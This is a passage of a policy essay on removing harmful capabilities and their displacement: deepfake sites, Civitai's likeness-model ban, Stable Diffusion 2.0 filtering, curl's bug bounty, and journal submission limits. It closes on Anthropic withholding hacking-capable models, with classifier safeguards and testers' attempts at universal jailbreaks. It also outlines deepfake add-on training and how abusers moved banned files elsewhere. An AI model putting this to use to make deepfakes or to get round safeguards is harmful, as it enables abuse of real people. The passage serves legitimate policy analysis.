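4. Carry that weighted average forward past the vote. This is the expected level, and the gap between it and the real count is the estimated effect.
5. Repeat the exercise for each of the other sections, as if it had been the target. For each one, divide the average squared error after the vote by the average squared error before it. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of 27 sections, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 27, or about 0.037.

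| Section and measure | Average weekly gap from expected level | Rank of the ratio | Chance of so high a rank by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan Adult Requests, posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A deepfakes, posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A deepfakes, new contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B "AI-generated", posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B "AI-generated", new contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
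| Website B "Fakes", posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B "Celebrities", posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

The extra posts amount to about half of an average week's total in Website A's deepfake section, a third on the 4chan board and a ninth in Website B's AI section. Posting fell below its expected level only in Website B's "Celebrities" section, and that drop could easily be chance. Users may also have changed how they labelled their posts.

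The 4chan figure is the largest but the least reliable. With only ten sections to compare, the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.1. The whole site was also offline from April 14 to April 25, so its recovery overlapped with the vote. The board is still useful for studying demand. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86.1% were requests for synthetic sexual images of real people, often girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

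The results are good evidence that the vote and the closure did not reduce activity on these sites, but much weaker evidence that they caused the increase, though Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that they did. Activity on Website A began to rise above its expected level in mid-March, when MrDeepfakes was still open. Users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a March 16 deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Moving the start date to March 16 barely changes the estimated gap, which becomes 763 posts a week.

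The increase also looks too big to come only from people leaving MrDeepfakes. That site had 1,880 contributors over its lifetime, while Website A alone gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than expected in 23 weeks. However, this figure can count the same person twice, and some of the new contributors may have been MrDeepfakes viewers who had never posted there.

Better tools could explain part of the rise. Alibaba released Wan 2.1, an open-weight video generator, in late February 2025, a few weeks before activity on Website A began rising sharply. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) attributes 66.5% of the AI videos on the 4chan board in early 2026 to Wan models. A new generator helps people make deepfakes but has little effect on the comparison sections, so this method would attribute the generator's effect to the vote.

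The method also cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, because they came a week apart and all three sites experienced both. The law might have deterred some people while the closure sent others to look for another site, and the weekly counts would show only the combined effect. Most of the law's mechanisms were also not yet operating. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) note in *It Takes a Forum* that the duty to remove reported images began only on May 19, 2026, almost eight months after the counts ended.

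The counts also omit abuse that never reached these three sites. Some long-standing 4chan users told others that they had moved to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, and one said that the law didn't technically cover it. The counts also don't show that people gave up if newcomers outnumber them. Calculating d for MrDeepfakes would require following its former users individually, which nobody has done.

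The 4chan board was still busy nearly a year later. Cui and colleagues collected 80,366 posts there over 41 days in early 2026, or about 13,700 a week, compared with roughly 10,000 a week in the earlier study. They estimate that 55.8% of the sexual fakes showed people who were not celebrities. MrDeepfakes had excluded private individuals, who usually have fewer resources to fight back. If some of its users now make fakes of people they know, this displaced abuse may do more harm than the closure prevented.

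### Civitai's ban on real people

Civitai is the leading library of community-made models and add-on files for open-weight image generators. It hosts tools for making deepfakes, whereas MrDeepfakes hosted finished videos. Much of Civitai's content is harmless, and anime characters are especially popular.

An image generator draws most people badly because it has seen few pictures of them, but an add-on file can teach it one person's face. The usual type is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The generator stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. A LoRA leaves each grid W unchanged and adds a learned correction to it, giving W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they hold only 16,000 in total, so the file is small and quick to train. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins,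 Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a good home computer could be enough to train one.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found that 33,804 of the 221,304 add-ons Civitai offered in January 2025, or 15.3%, were labeled as copying a real person. Hawkins and colleagues counted 14.9 million downloads of models tagged "Celebrity", and 96% of the deepfake models they examined in detail depicted women.

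Civitai already prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its own pages but allowed the add-ons, so a file could comply with the rules if its sample pictures were not sexual, whatever people did with it afterwards. Civitai could inspect what users posted but not what they generated on their own computers, so it caught effectively none of the abuse that happened there.

The site also let users offer others payment for a picture or an add-on that they couldn't make themselves. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) identified 323 requests for deepfakes, some of them explicit, among 4,847 requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025.

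In May 2025, Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) attributes the decision to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. The ban removed a capability by excluding a defined class of files from the site. Honest users lost some parodies and fan art, and people who had uploaded models of themselves lost a convenient place to share them.

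Deepfake makers then worked together to archive more than 5,000 of the files and upload them to Hugging Face, a much larger, general-purpose model library. Its rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some files stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 deepfake models on Hugging Face in a search limited to reasonably popular versions of two model families.

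About 5,000 files is 15% of the 33,804, but the share of abuse that survived the ban is probably higher, because people would have saved the most popular files first. The 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 0.3% of the total, accounted for nearly 10% of all downloads. Many people also had copies already. Cui and colleagues found that when 4chan users recommended sexual models to each other, 98.7% of the links led to a single archive. Of the models shared through it, 63% had disappeared from their original library at least once but were still available.

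The ban caused abusers some trouble. In July 2025, a 4chan user complained that people now had to make new celebrity add-ons privately and that files for two women could not be found. Talk of such tools on the forum rose briefly in July and August, which Medeiros and colleagues interpret as possible displacement, though the two-month delay makes the connection uncertain. Users who couldn't make their own images got little help. By the researchers' automated count, only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image received one. The figure of 62 is probably too low, but even if it were several times higher, most requests would have gone unanswered.

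Civitai's ban makes it harder to use add-ons made for a particular person's face, but abusers need these add-ons less as the technology improves. Current video generators can animate a person from a single photograph without one.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 without the pornography

Stability AI tried to remove the capability before anyone could download it. The company had trained the first version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on web images that included a great deal of pornography, and released it in August 2022. For version 2.0, released that November, the company filtered sexual images out of the training data. Users couldn't undo this by deleting a few lines of code, as they could with the first version's safety filter, because the new model had barely learned to draw sexual images.

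According to The Decoder, Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, said that no critic had explained why it would make sense to release a model trained on both sexual images and images of children. Such a model can combine the two, so removing either one makes this much harder.

PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) reported that users complained the company had "nerfed" the model. They had lost nudity, but many were more upset that they could no longer imitate particular artists, above all the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski. Celebrities had also become harder to draw. According to Mostaque, as reported by Fortune (2022), only the loss of sexual content came from filtering the data, and the other losses came from a change in how the model processed text. The anger was therefore not all a reaction to the removal of pornography.

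The filter also had a drawback, because removing a capability this way still depends on a detector. Software estimated how likely each training picture was to be sexual, and for version 2.0 Stability rejected anything that scored above 10%, a threshold low enough to produce many false positives. When the company released version 2.1 two weeks later, it acknowledged that the filter had drastically cut the number of people in the training data, which made the model worse at drawing them. To make version 2.1, Stability trained 2.0 further, most of the time with the threshold raised to 98%. It still filtered the data, according to the model card that Microsoft hosts for version 2.1, but the higher threshold excluded only pictures that the software rated as almost certain to be sexual.

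People made far less pornography with version 2 than with version 1. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three sexual terms and found 128 results for the 2.x models, compared with at least 179,345 for 1.x. They also counted 186 add-ons tagged as sexual for 2.x and 37,075 for 1.x. They take this as evidence that filtering works, but say other changes to the model may have contributed.

Judging by their own figures, most of the difference probably has another cause. They give the ratio of sexual to non-sexual add-ons as 0.20 for 2.x and 0.49 for 1.x, which implies about 930 non-sexual add-ons for 2.x and about 76,000 for 1.x. Sexual add-ons were therefore about 200 times rarer for the newer model, but non-sexual ones were also about 80 times rarer. Users had abandoned version 2 for nearly everything. The filter may have helped drive them away, but a model that few people use is weak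 evidence of how much abuse a filter would prevent in a popular one.

Users could abandon Stable Diffusion 2.0 because they still had version 1. Anyone who had downloaded version 1 could keep using it indefinitely, and newcomers could still get a copy. More than two years after the release of 2.0, Hawkins and colleagues found that people were downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face over three million times a month. Mostaque pointed out that users could retrain version 2 on sexual images, but few had reason to while version 1 was available.

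The attempt was also short-lived. Stability released its next major model, SDXL, in July 2023, and Civitai soon filled with sexual material made with it. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability had resumed training on sexual images, though the company published no details. When Stable Diffusion 3 drew badly deformed bodies in 2024, some users blamed filtering again, but 404 Media could not confirm the cause.

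Filtering can also fail. Alibaba says it screened all of Wan 2.1's training data for inappropriate content, yet Wan became the leading open-weight model for sexual video. Alibaba has not explained how strict its screening was. Users have also retrained the model with add-ons, and filtering makes such retraining more laborious but can't prevent it.

### Why some abuse moves and some stops

Criminologists have long studied displacement, which is often smaller than people expect. In *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, Clarke and Mayhew (1988) studied the gradual removal of carbon monoxide from household gas. Gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Over that period, annual gas suicides fell by roughly 2,300 and total suicides by about 2,000, from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicide was increasing in most of Europe.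 If nothing else changed, displacement (d) was only about 0.1 to 0.15.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that hijackings fell after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, but assassinations increased, as did other kinds of hostage-taking. Terrorists who could no longer get weapons onto planes chose targets without metal detectors.

Most crime prevention lies between these cases. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations included 574 checks for displacement, and 26% found it. In 27%, the opposite happened, and crime also fell in places or categories that the measure didn't cover. In the 13 studies that allowed a full comparison, displacement was usually smaller than the original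 reduction.

That average is a poor guide to deepfakes because a deepfake maker only has to open another website, while a burglar who moves to another district has to travel there and learn the area. Evaluators can also overlook crime that moves outside the area they study, just as counts from three websites miss activity in private chat groups.

Motivation explains much of the difference between the gas and airport cases. A suicidal crisis often passes, and many people who could not act at once never did. A terrorist group has a lasting aim and can plan around an obstacle. Deepfake makers range from impulsive users, such as a teenager who tries a nudification app because a friend sent a link, to committed ones, such as the Civitai user who uploaded 975 celebrity models. Someone that committed will probably find another library. Kamachee and colleagues argue that small obstacles matter because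 many perpetrators are unskilled minors. They cite research which found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined people could still find the copies.

People who promote these tools for a reward may be even easier to discourage, because someone who wants credits has less reason to persist than someone who wants pictures of a particular woman. On Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues found that two-thirds of the users who mentioned a nudification app also posted a referral link, which typically earned them free credits. In October 2025, the most-mentioned app reserved the right to cancel credits, and mentions of it dropped sharply, though some users switched to competitors.

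An estimate of d therefore has to weight people by how much abuse they commit. Suppose that committed users are a fifth of all abusers but produce 60% of the abuse, and that 95% of their abuse moves elsewhere, compared with 30% for everyone else. Counting people equally gives a d of 0.43, but weighting them by abuse gives 0.69, so a closure can discourage most abusers and still leave most of the abuse. These numbers are invented, but the concentration of requests to Grok among a few users suggests that the pattern is realistic.

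Substitutes matter as much as motivation. Natural gas heated homes as well as the gas it replaced, so honest users lost almost nothing, while suicidal people were left with less immediate alternatives. Abusers of image generators, by contrast, had an excellent substitute in version 1 of Stable Diffusion, and honest users who moved to version 2 got a model that was worse at drawing people.

The old gas also left no copies, so once a supplier had converted a street, nobody there could keep using it. Stability could not recall version 1, and Civitai could not delete add-ons from its users' computers. The best time to remove a capability from downloadable files is therefore before their first release. Cui and colleagues similarly think model libraries should concentrate on stopping harmful models from being published instead of deleting them later. A library that did so would still rely on detection,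 but the task would be easier. It would have to recognise that a file copies a real person, which the name and sample pictures often reveal, rather than predict what a stranger will do with it.

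## Bug bounties, journals and code projects that closed open submissions

A model library can check files as people upload them. Magazines, preprint servers and software projects also check what strangers send in, but a person usually has to read each submission. AI lets people produce a short story, a survey paper or a report of a security flaw with almost no effort, while reading one takes as long as ever.

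A junk submission does most of its harm by using up a reader's time, and an editor who reads it and correctly rejects it has already lost that time. Detection therefore helps only if software can do it or a person can do it at a glance. Many senders also mean no harm, and some believe a chatbot has helped them find something important.

### curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. It runs in an estimated thirty billion installations, in everything from phones to cars. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), a blog post by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg.

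According to the post, about 20% of the other reports received in 2025 were "AI slop", typically confident descriptions of flaws that did not exist, and Stenberg suspected AI in many more. Only about 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. That adds up to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report, or between 30 and 240 hours for each real vulnerability. Some team members had perhaps three hours a week available.

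Stenberg tried milder measures first. According to LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software, he added a form that required reporters to say whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but new users have no reputation to lose.

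At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws, but anyone could still submit one, at first through the code-hosting site GitHub and from March 1 through HackerOne again. In late February, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the number of reports had dropped substantially. He wasn't sure why, since the move to GitHub might have put people off as much as the loss of the money.

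The reports soon came back, and they were much better. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% were real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the slop. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) adds that almost every report now showed signs of AI. On one Thursday in May the team received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg's newsletter, May 18, 2026).

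Ending the payments probably explains little of this improvement. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, and curl's bounty can hardly have affected the quality of their reports. Better AI tools are the likelier cause, and some were already useful while the bounty was running. In October 2025, the team finished checking 809 possible problems found by two AI code analysers and fixed the roughly 15% that were real, according to Stenberg's October 17 newsletter. The clearest effect of ending the bounty is therefore the quiet February, though that also has another possible explanation.

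Ending the bounty also seems to have done little harm. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 by mid-November, the same number that the bounty rewarded in its first six years. Payments might have attracted more reports, but the maintainers could barely cope with the ones they had. Security companies still have a reason to look for flaws in famous software, because they can advertise what they find. Skilled individuals who earned part of their living from bounties are more likely to have lost out, but nobody has counted how many stopped looking at curl.

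A ban on AI-assisted reports would have done far more harm. Stenberg wrote that by the autumn of 2026, every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. A ban enforced with a perfect detector would have rejected all of them, including those that described real flaws.

### A month without reports

Better reports increased the maintainers' workload. If one report takes between 1.5 and 12 hours, two a week take at most 24 hours, but seven a week can take 84. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

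*curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) then announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July. This was full capability removal, since it applied to excellent reports as well as bad ones. But paying customers kept their support, a form of restricted access.

The maintainers loved the break. They rested and worked on features they had neglected for months. Stenberg believed that one person had emailed him a report anyway, which he ignored, and no emergency arose, according to his blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026). He had expected a flood of delayed reports when the channel reopened on August 3. The first arrived within 30 minutes, but only seven came in that week, and only one of them described a confirmed vulnerability, according to his newsletter *Daniel's week* (August 2026). At May's rate, July would have brought over 30 reports, so most of the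 people who would have sent them had evidently not been waiting for the channel to reopen.

Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of September 5, 2026 that the queue was long again and that most of it came from Aisle, an AI security company. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first high-severity flaw in three years.

Because of the closure, any flaw that an outsider found in July stayed unfixed for up to a month longer. In August, Stenberg did not know whether attackers had benefited, though he said he would be surprised if they had. Serious flaws in curl are rare, so the closure was fairly safe, but it would be riskier for software with a worse security record.

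On October 26, curl also ended confidentiality for minor flaws. Reporters must now post these publicly on GitHub, and only flaws of high or critical severity stay private until the project has fixed them. Over 90% of recent reports were of lower severity. Outsiders can now help assess and fix the problems, but attackers also learn about them a little earlier.

In November, a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. So 11% of the reports identified vulnerabilities, and 91% identified something worth fixing. A filter that rejected everything except vulnerabilities would have discarded 36 useful bug reports.

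### A magazine, an archive and GitHub

*Clarkesworld* is a science fiction magazine that pays 12 cents a word and normally receives about 1,100 stories a month. Before October 2022, its editor, Neil Clarke, banned fewer than 25 people a month for submitting plagiarised or machine-written stories. After the release of ChatGPT, he banned 50 in December and nearly 120 in January, according to Fast Company Middle East (2023). He closed submissions on February 20, 2023. NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023) reported that the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month.

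At a base rate of 42%, shutting everyone out for a while is easy to defend, and *Clarkesworld* reopened later in the year. Meanwhile, honest writers lost one of the better-paying markets in their field and had to wait or send their work elsewhere. In a post quoted by Willison (2023), Clarke noted that the problem was worst at well-known magazines that were always open, and less severe at those with limited submission windows or lower pay. He thought this was because websites promoting ways to earn money by writing steered people to the always-open magazines. A short submission window may therefore deter many of these people while only delaying patient writers.

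The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has permanently restricted two kinds of computer science submission. Since October 31, 2025, it has taken review articles, which survey earlier research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference has accepted them. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced the change. 404 Media reported arXiv's complaint that many of the review articles it received were little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule shifts the work of detection to peer reviewers, who are also mostly unpaid.

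The ban on reviews also misses most AI-written papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates that, over three years, AI use was higher in computer science reviews (21.4%) than in other papers (14.0%). But there were far more of the other papers, and by one of its estimates AI generated 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers, so the ban leaves about 85% of AI-written papers untouched. The paper concludes that the ban makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. That goes slightly too far, because arXiv was complaining about empty papers, and a review can be empty more easily than a paper that has to report a result. These estimates don't measure how many papers of either kind were empty.

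The rule's uneven effect across fields is a more serious problem. According to the paper, it affects nearly 50% of papers in Computers and Society, where people often write arguments and overviews, but only 3% of those in Computer Vision. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) suggests creating respected venues for surveys, which would give honest authors a better substitute.

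*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) raises a different objection. Its model considers readers who rely on a summary of the literature, which adopts the view of most papers. Suppose that AI gets some question wrong, and a share s of papers simply repeat its answer. The other papers are careful, and a share q of those are right. If reviewers accept every paper that agrees with the AI but only a share r of those that disagree, the correct answer keeps its majority only when

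s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r))

When q is 0.9, an archive that accepts everything (r = 1) can tolerate up to 44% of papers repeating the AI. If reviewers reject half of the dissenting papers, the limit falls to 26%. arXiv gives up some of that protection by requiring peer review. How much it gives up depends on whether reviewers really reject dissenting papers that often, and the calculation leaves out the moderators' time.

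arXiv has also made it harder for newcomers to submit anything. Since January 21, 2026, a first-time author has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, Jones (2026) reports. Previously an email address at a reputable institution was enough. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor. Someone without contacts in the field may have nobody to ask, however good the paper is.

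Open-source projects can do something similar on GitHub, which lets maintainers turn off pull requests (proposed changes to the code) or limit who can open them. If only existing collaborators can open them, the project loses first-time contributors. Of the 43 people who wrote code for curl's September release, 29 had never contributed code to curl before. Most of them probably made small changes, but a project has to recruit its future regulars from people like these, and a newcomer who can only modify a private copy of the code is unlikely to become one.

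### What detectors of AI text can do

When a Twitter user suggested that Clarke scan submissions with an AI detector, he replied that none of the tools were reliable enough. He was right at the time. OpenAI's 2023 classifier would have caught only about 130 of his 500 machine-written stories and wrongly flagged 63 of the 700 by honest authors. Clarke got better results by checking for certain traits in the stories and in how people submitted them.

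Detectors have since improved. The company behind Pangram, a commercial detector, estimates that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*. At that rate, Clarke could have expected about one false accusation across 14 batches of 700 honest stories. Even at a hundred times that rate, 1%, he would have wrongly flagged only about seven authors in a batch, few enough for him to read their stories before deciding.

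Pangram's figure is its own estimate, and it doesn't cover the AI text that the tool misses. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) cites earlier research in which paraphrasing defeated detectors and detectors wrongly flagged the work of non-native English writers. The rate of false flags for these writers could be much higher than the average of one in 10,000.

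The newsletter platform Substack built Pangram into its site, so any user can scan a post and see a score for how much of it AI wrote. Writers protested. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, argued that one false accusation could ruin a reputation almost permanently. Mack Collier, who writes a small newsletter, objected for a different reason. He uses AI openly and thinks it improves his writing, so readers would learn little from even a correct flag about whether his post was worth reading.

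Substack uses the score only as information, and it doesn't affect which posts the platform recommends. Writers can report mistaken scans of their posts, remove them or turn detection off. These are sensible protections against false positives, but they also let anyone with something to hide opt out. The tool therefore works best on writers who don't mind being scanned, unless readers start to treat opting out as evidence against the writer.

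Most large platforms focus more on what a post contains than on how someone made it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-made content, mostly by applying their existing content rules to it and labelling it.

X could not close submissions for a month as Clarke and Stenberg did, because posting is the whole service, so it has to rely on detection and on limits for individual accounts. In July 2026 it spent 24 hours posting live updates about its campaign against chatbot spam, as Montti (2026) reported in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. The updates offered a look at how the spam evolves and how X counters it, and were available to spammers too. Even without them, a spammer on a social network can see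 within minutes which posts survive and adjust the next batch, while someone who sends bad stories to a magazine gets only an occasional rejection.

### How writers adapt to a detector

Honest writers adapt as well, and Jagadeesan and colleagues built a mathematical model of how they do it. Each writer could produce one text by hand and another entirely with AI, and chooses a share α of the work to give to the AI. The result is a blend of the two. The detector looks at a single feature of it, such as the number of stock phrases, and flags the text if that feature exceeds a threshold. The writer can edit the feature down before submitting. The writer then tries to maximise

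quality − β (if flagged) − γ(1 − α) − C

Here β is the penalty for a flag, γ is the extra effort of writing everything by hand, and C is the effort of editing. Quality depends on the detected feature and on many others the detector does not use.

Surprisingly, a detector leads some people in the model to use more AI. Here is an example with invented numbers and γ set to zero for simplicity. Each stock phrase lowers quality by one point. The AI's draft is five points better in other respects, perhaps because it has a clearer structure. Removing stock phrases from a draft takes six points of effort, plus half a point for each phrase removed.

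| | Writer's own draft | AI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 4 | 10 |
| Quality in other respects | 0 | +5 |
| Writer's total without editing | −4 | −5 |
| Writer's total after removing every phrase | −8 | −6 |

Without a detector, the writer submits the handwritten draft unedited, because −4 is the best total available. If a detector heavily penalizes any stock phrase, the writer has to edit either draft. The AI's draft is then the better starting point, so the writer switches from using no AI to using only AI.

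This happens only because the detector would have flagged the writer's own draft. The people who turn to AI because of a detector can therefore include the people it falsely flags.

The submitted text is much better than before: its quality has risen from −4 to +5. The detector has therefore worked for a magazine that only wanted better prose, but not for a school that installed it to make pupils write for themselves.

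A detector can also make the text worse. A second writer, perhaps a researcher with good results and poor English, has a draft that contains no stock phrases and scores 0. The AI's draft contains three but is again five points better otherwise, so it scores 2, and without a detector the writer would use it. Removing the three phrases would lose the writer 7.5 points, more than the AI's draft is worth. With the detector, the writer returns to the handwritten draft, and quality falls from 2 to 0, even though the detector penalised a real fault.

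In the model, the detected feature never falls when writers gain access to AI and never rises when a detector arrives. Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same pattern in arXiv abstracts, where words such as "delve" became much more common after the release of ChatGPT and then declined, perhaps because people had learned to recognise them. The decline is poor evidence that researchers are using less AI, since the first writer in the example removed every stock phrase and used more AI.

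The theorems prove that such writers can exist but don't establish how common they are. The model is still useful for choosing what to detect. A good target is a fault that people can hide only by fixing it. In 2026, arXiv applied this kind of test when it introduced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain unmistakable evidence that nobody checked the AI's output. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot remarks, 404 Media reports. After the ban, the authors can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. To avoid the penalty, authors have to check their references, which is what readers want them to do.

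Deleting a chatbot's leftover remarks takes seconds, however, and proves nothing about the rest of the paper. Someone also has to notice the evidence, and arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, its highest monthly total, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. The headline's "unenforceable" seems too strong for invented references, which software can look up, but it seems fair for carelessness that leaves no such trace.

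### Deposits, reputation and caps

Some measures reduce junk without anyone having to judge how a text was written. Stenberg considered a deposit that reporters would get back if their report proved sound. The bounty's average award was about $1,100, so someone whose reports were right 5% of the time could expect about $55 per report, and a $60 deposit would have turned that into a small loss. A researcher who was right half the time would still have made about $520 per report. The deposit might therefore have led people to act on what they knew about the quality of their own work, before curl's team had to read anything.

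Charging for submissions works less well on people who have no idea how good their work is. Someone who trusts a chatbot's claim to have found a critical flaw will pay $60 without hesitation, at least the first time. Stenberg also thought charging people was hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system to handle the money.

At a magazine like *Clarkesworld*, which has to reject nearly all of its 1,100 monthly stories, including many good ones, a deposit that authors lose on rejection would be a submission fee. Clarke ruled out charging for submissions because it would sacrifice too many legitimate authors, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023). He could refund every deposit except those on machine-written stories, but then he would need a reliable way to identify them, and an honest author whose story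 was misidentified would lose the deposit as well as a sale.

Reputation requirements are hardest on newcomers, as arXiv's endorsement rule shows. They fail if people can easily discard a bad reputation, which is why HackerOne's scores helped curl so little. Stenberg's wish list includes a minimum account age and the use of a reporter's record with other projects. A minimum age is easier on honest newcomers because they only have to wait, but patient spammers can get past it the same way.

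A cap on submissions per person would have done little against the slop of 2025, because it came from so many people. Stenberg complained that for each one who left there were a thousand more. Caps suit the bulk reports of 2026 better, because a few companies with good tools send many valid findings at once and maintainers need them at a manageable pace. Stenberg in effect imposed a cap in November, when he passed the scanner's 45 findings to his team over several days.

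Another approach is to make the quality of reports easier to check. Security reports increasingly include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, which a maintainer can run before reading hundreds of lines of explanation. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, but AI can now do it in a prompt or two. A working reproducer rules out invented flaws like those reported in 2025, but it can't show that a flaw matters. Many of the reports that exhausted curl's team in 2026 described real misbehaviour that appeared only when someone combined curl's options in ways no user would.

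## Withholding AI models that can find and exploit software flaws

The AI tools that helped outsiders find real flaws in curl are just as useful to someone who wants to attack it. An attacker usually finds a vulnerability, a mistake in the code that an outsider could abuse, and then develops an exploit, a working way to abuse it. Defenders look for the same mistakes to fix them, and sometimes build an exploit to prove that a mistake matters. A bank's security team and a thief could therefore use exactly the same words to ask an AI model to find flaws in the bank's payment software.

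In 2026, Anthropic handled its strongest models' ability to find and exploit software flaws in four successive ways, three that it chose and one that the US government imposed. From June, it offered the same underlying model as Mythos, with few safeguards against hacking, and as Fable, with strong ones.

| Response | When (2026) | Who went without | Best Anthropic model left to most of them |
|---|---|---|---|
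| Withholding Mythos Preview | From April 7 | Everyone outside about 50 organisations, later about 200 | Opus 4.6, then its successors |
| Detection in Fable 5 | June 9–12, and again from July 1 | Anyone whose request the software flagged | Opus 4.8 |
| Forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 to July 1 | Everyone, at first | Opus 4.8 |
| Vetted access to Mythos 5.2 | From November 9 | Users outside the vetting programmes, for flagged requests | Opus 4.8 for security, Opus 5 for biology |

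### The seven-month lead

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it said it did not plan to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company shared the model with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage for this work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

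Everyone kept the tools they already had, but defenders outside the project lost the chance to use a better one, so their loss depends on how much better it was.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen tests of hacking ability into a single index and plots models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, was about three months ahead. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also observed Mythos Preview carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks, work that would take human professionals days.

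Most of the tests in the index measure exploit development. The size of the advantage in discovering flaws is unclear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, with Anthropic paying much of the bill. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, which other AI tools had already searched thoroughly.

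This difference makes a stronger case for withholding than the headline figure does. Attackers need an exploit to use a flaw, but defenders can often repair the flaw without one. Outside defenders still had public models that were good at finding flaws, and those models helped them more than they helped attackers. Removing a capability works best when the available substitutes favor defenders in this way.

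Defenders without access still lost something useful. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw exists, and Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery may be fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. These abilities reduce the checking that people have to do, and small security teams and volunteer maintainers have the least time for it.

### A deliberately oversensitive filter

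Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Classifiers check each request, and when they detect one related to hacking, or to most of biology and chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on Anthropic's offensive hacking tests because the classifiers stopped it, though nobody was trying to evade them. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts, outside testers found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of tasks. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial.

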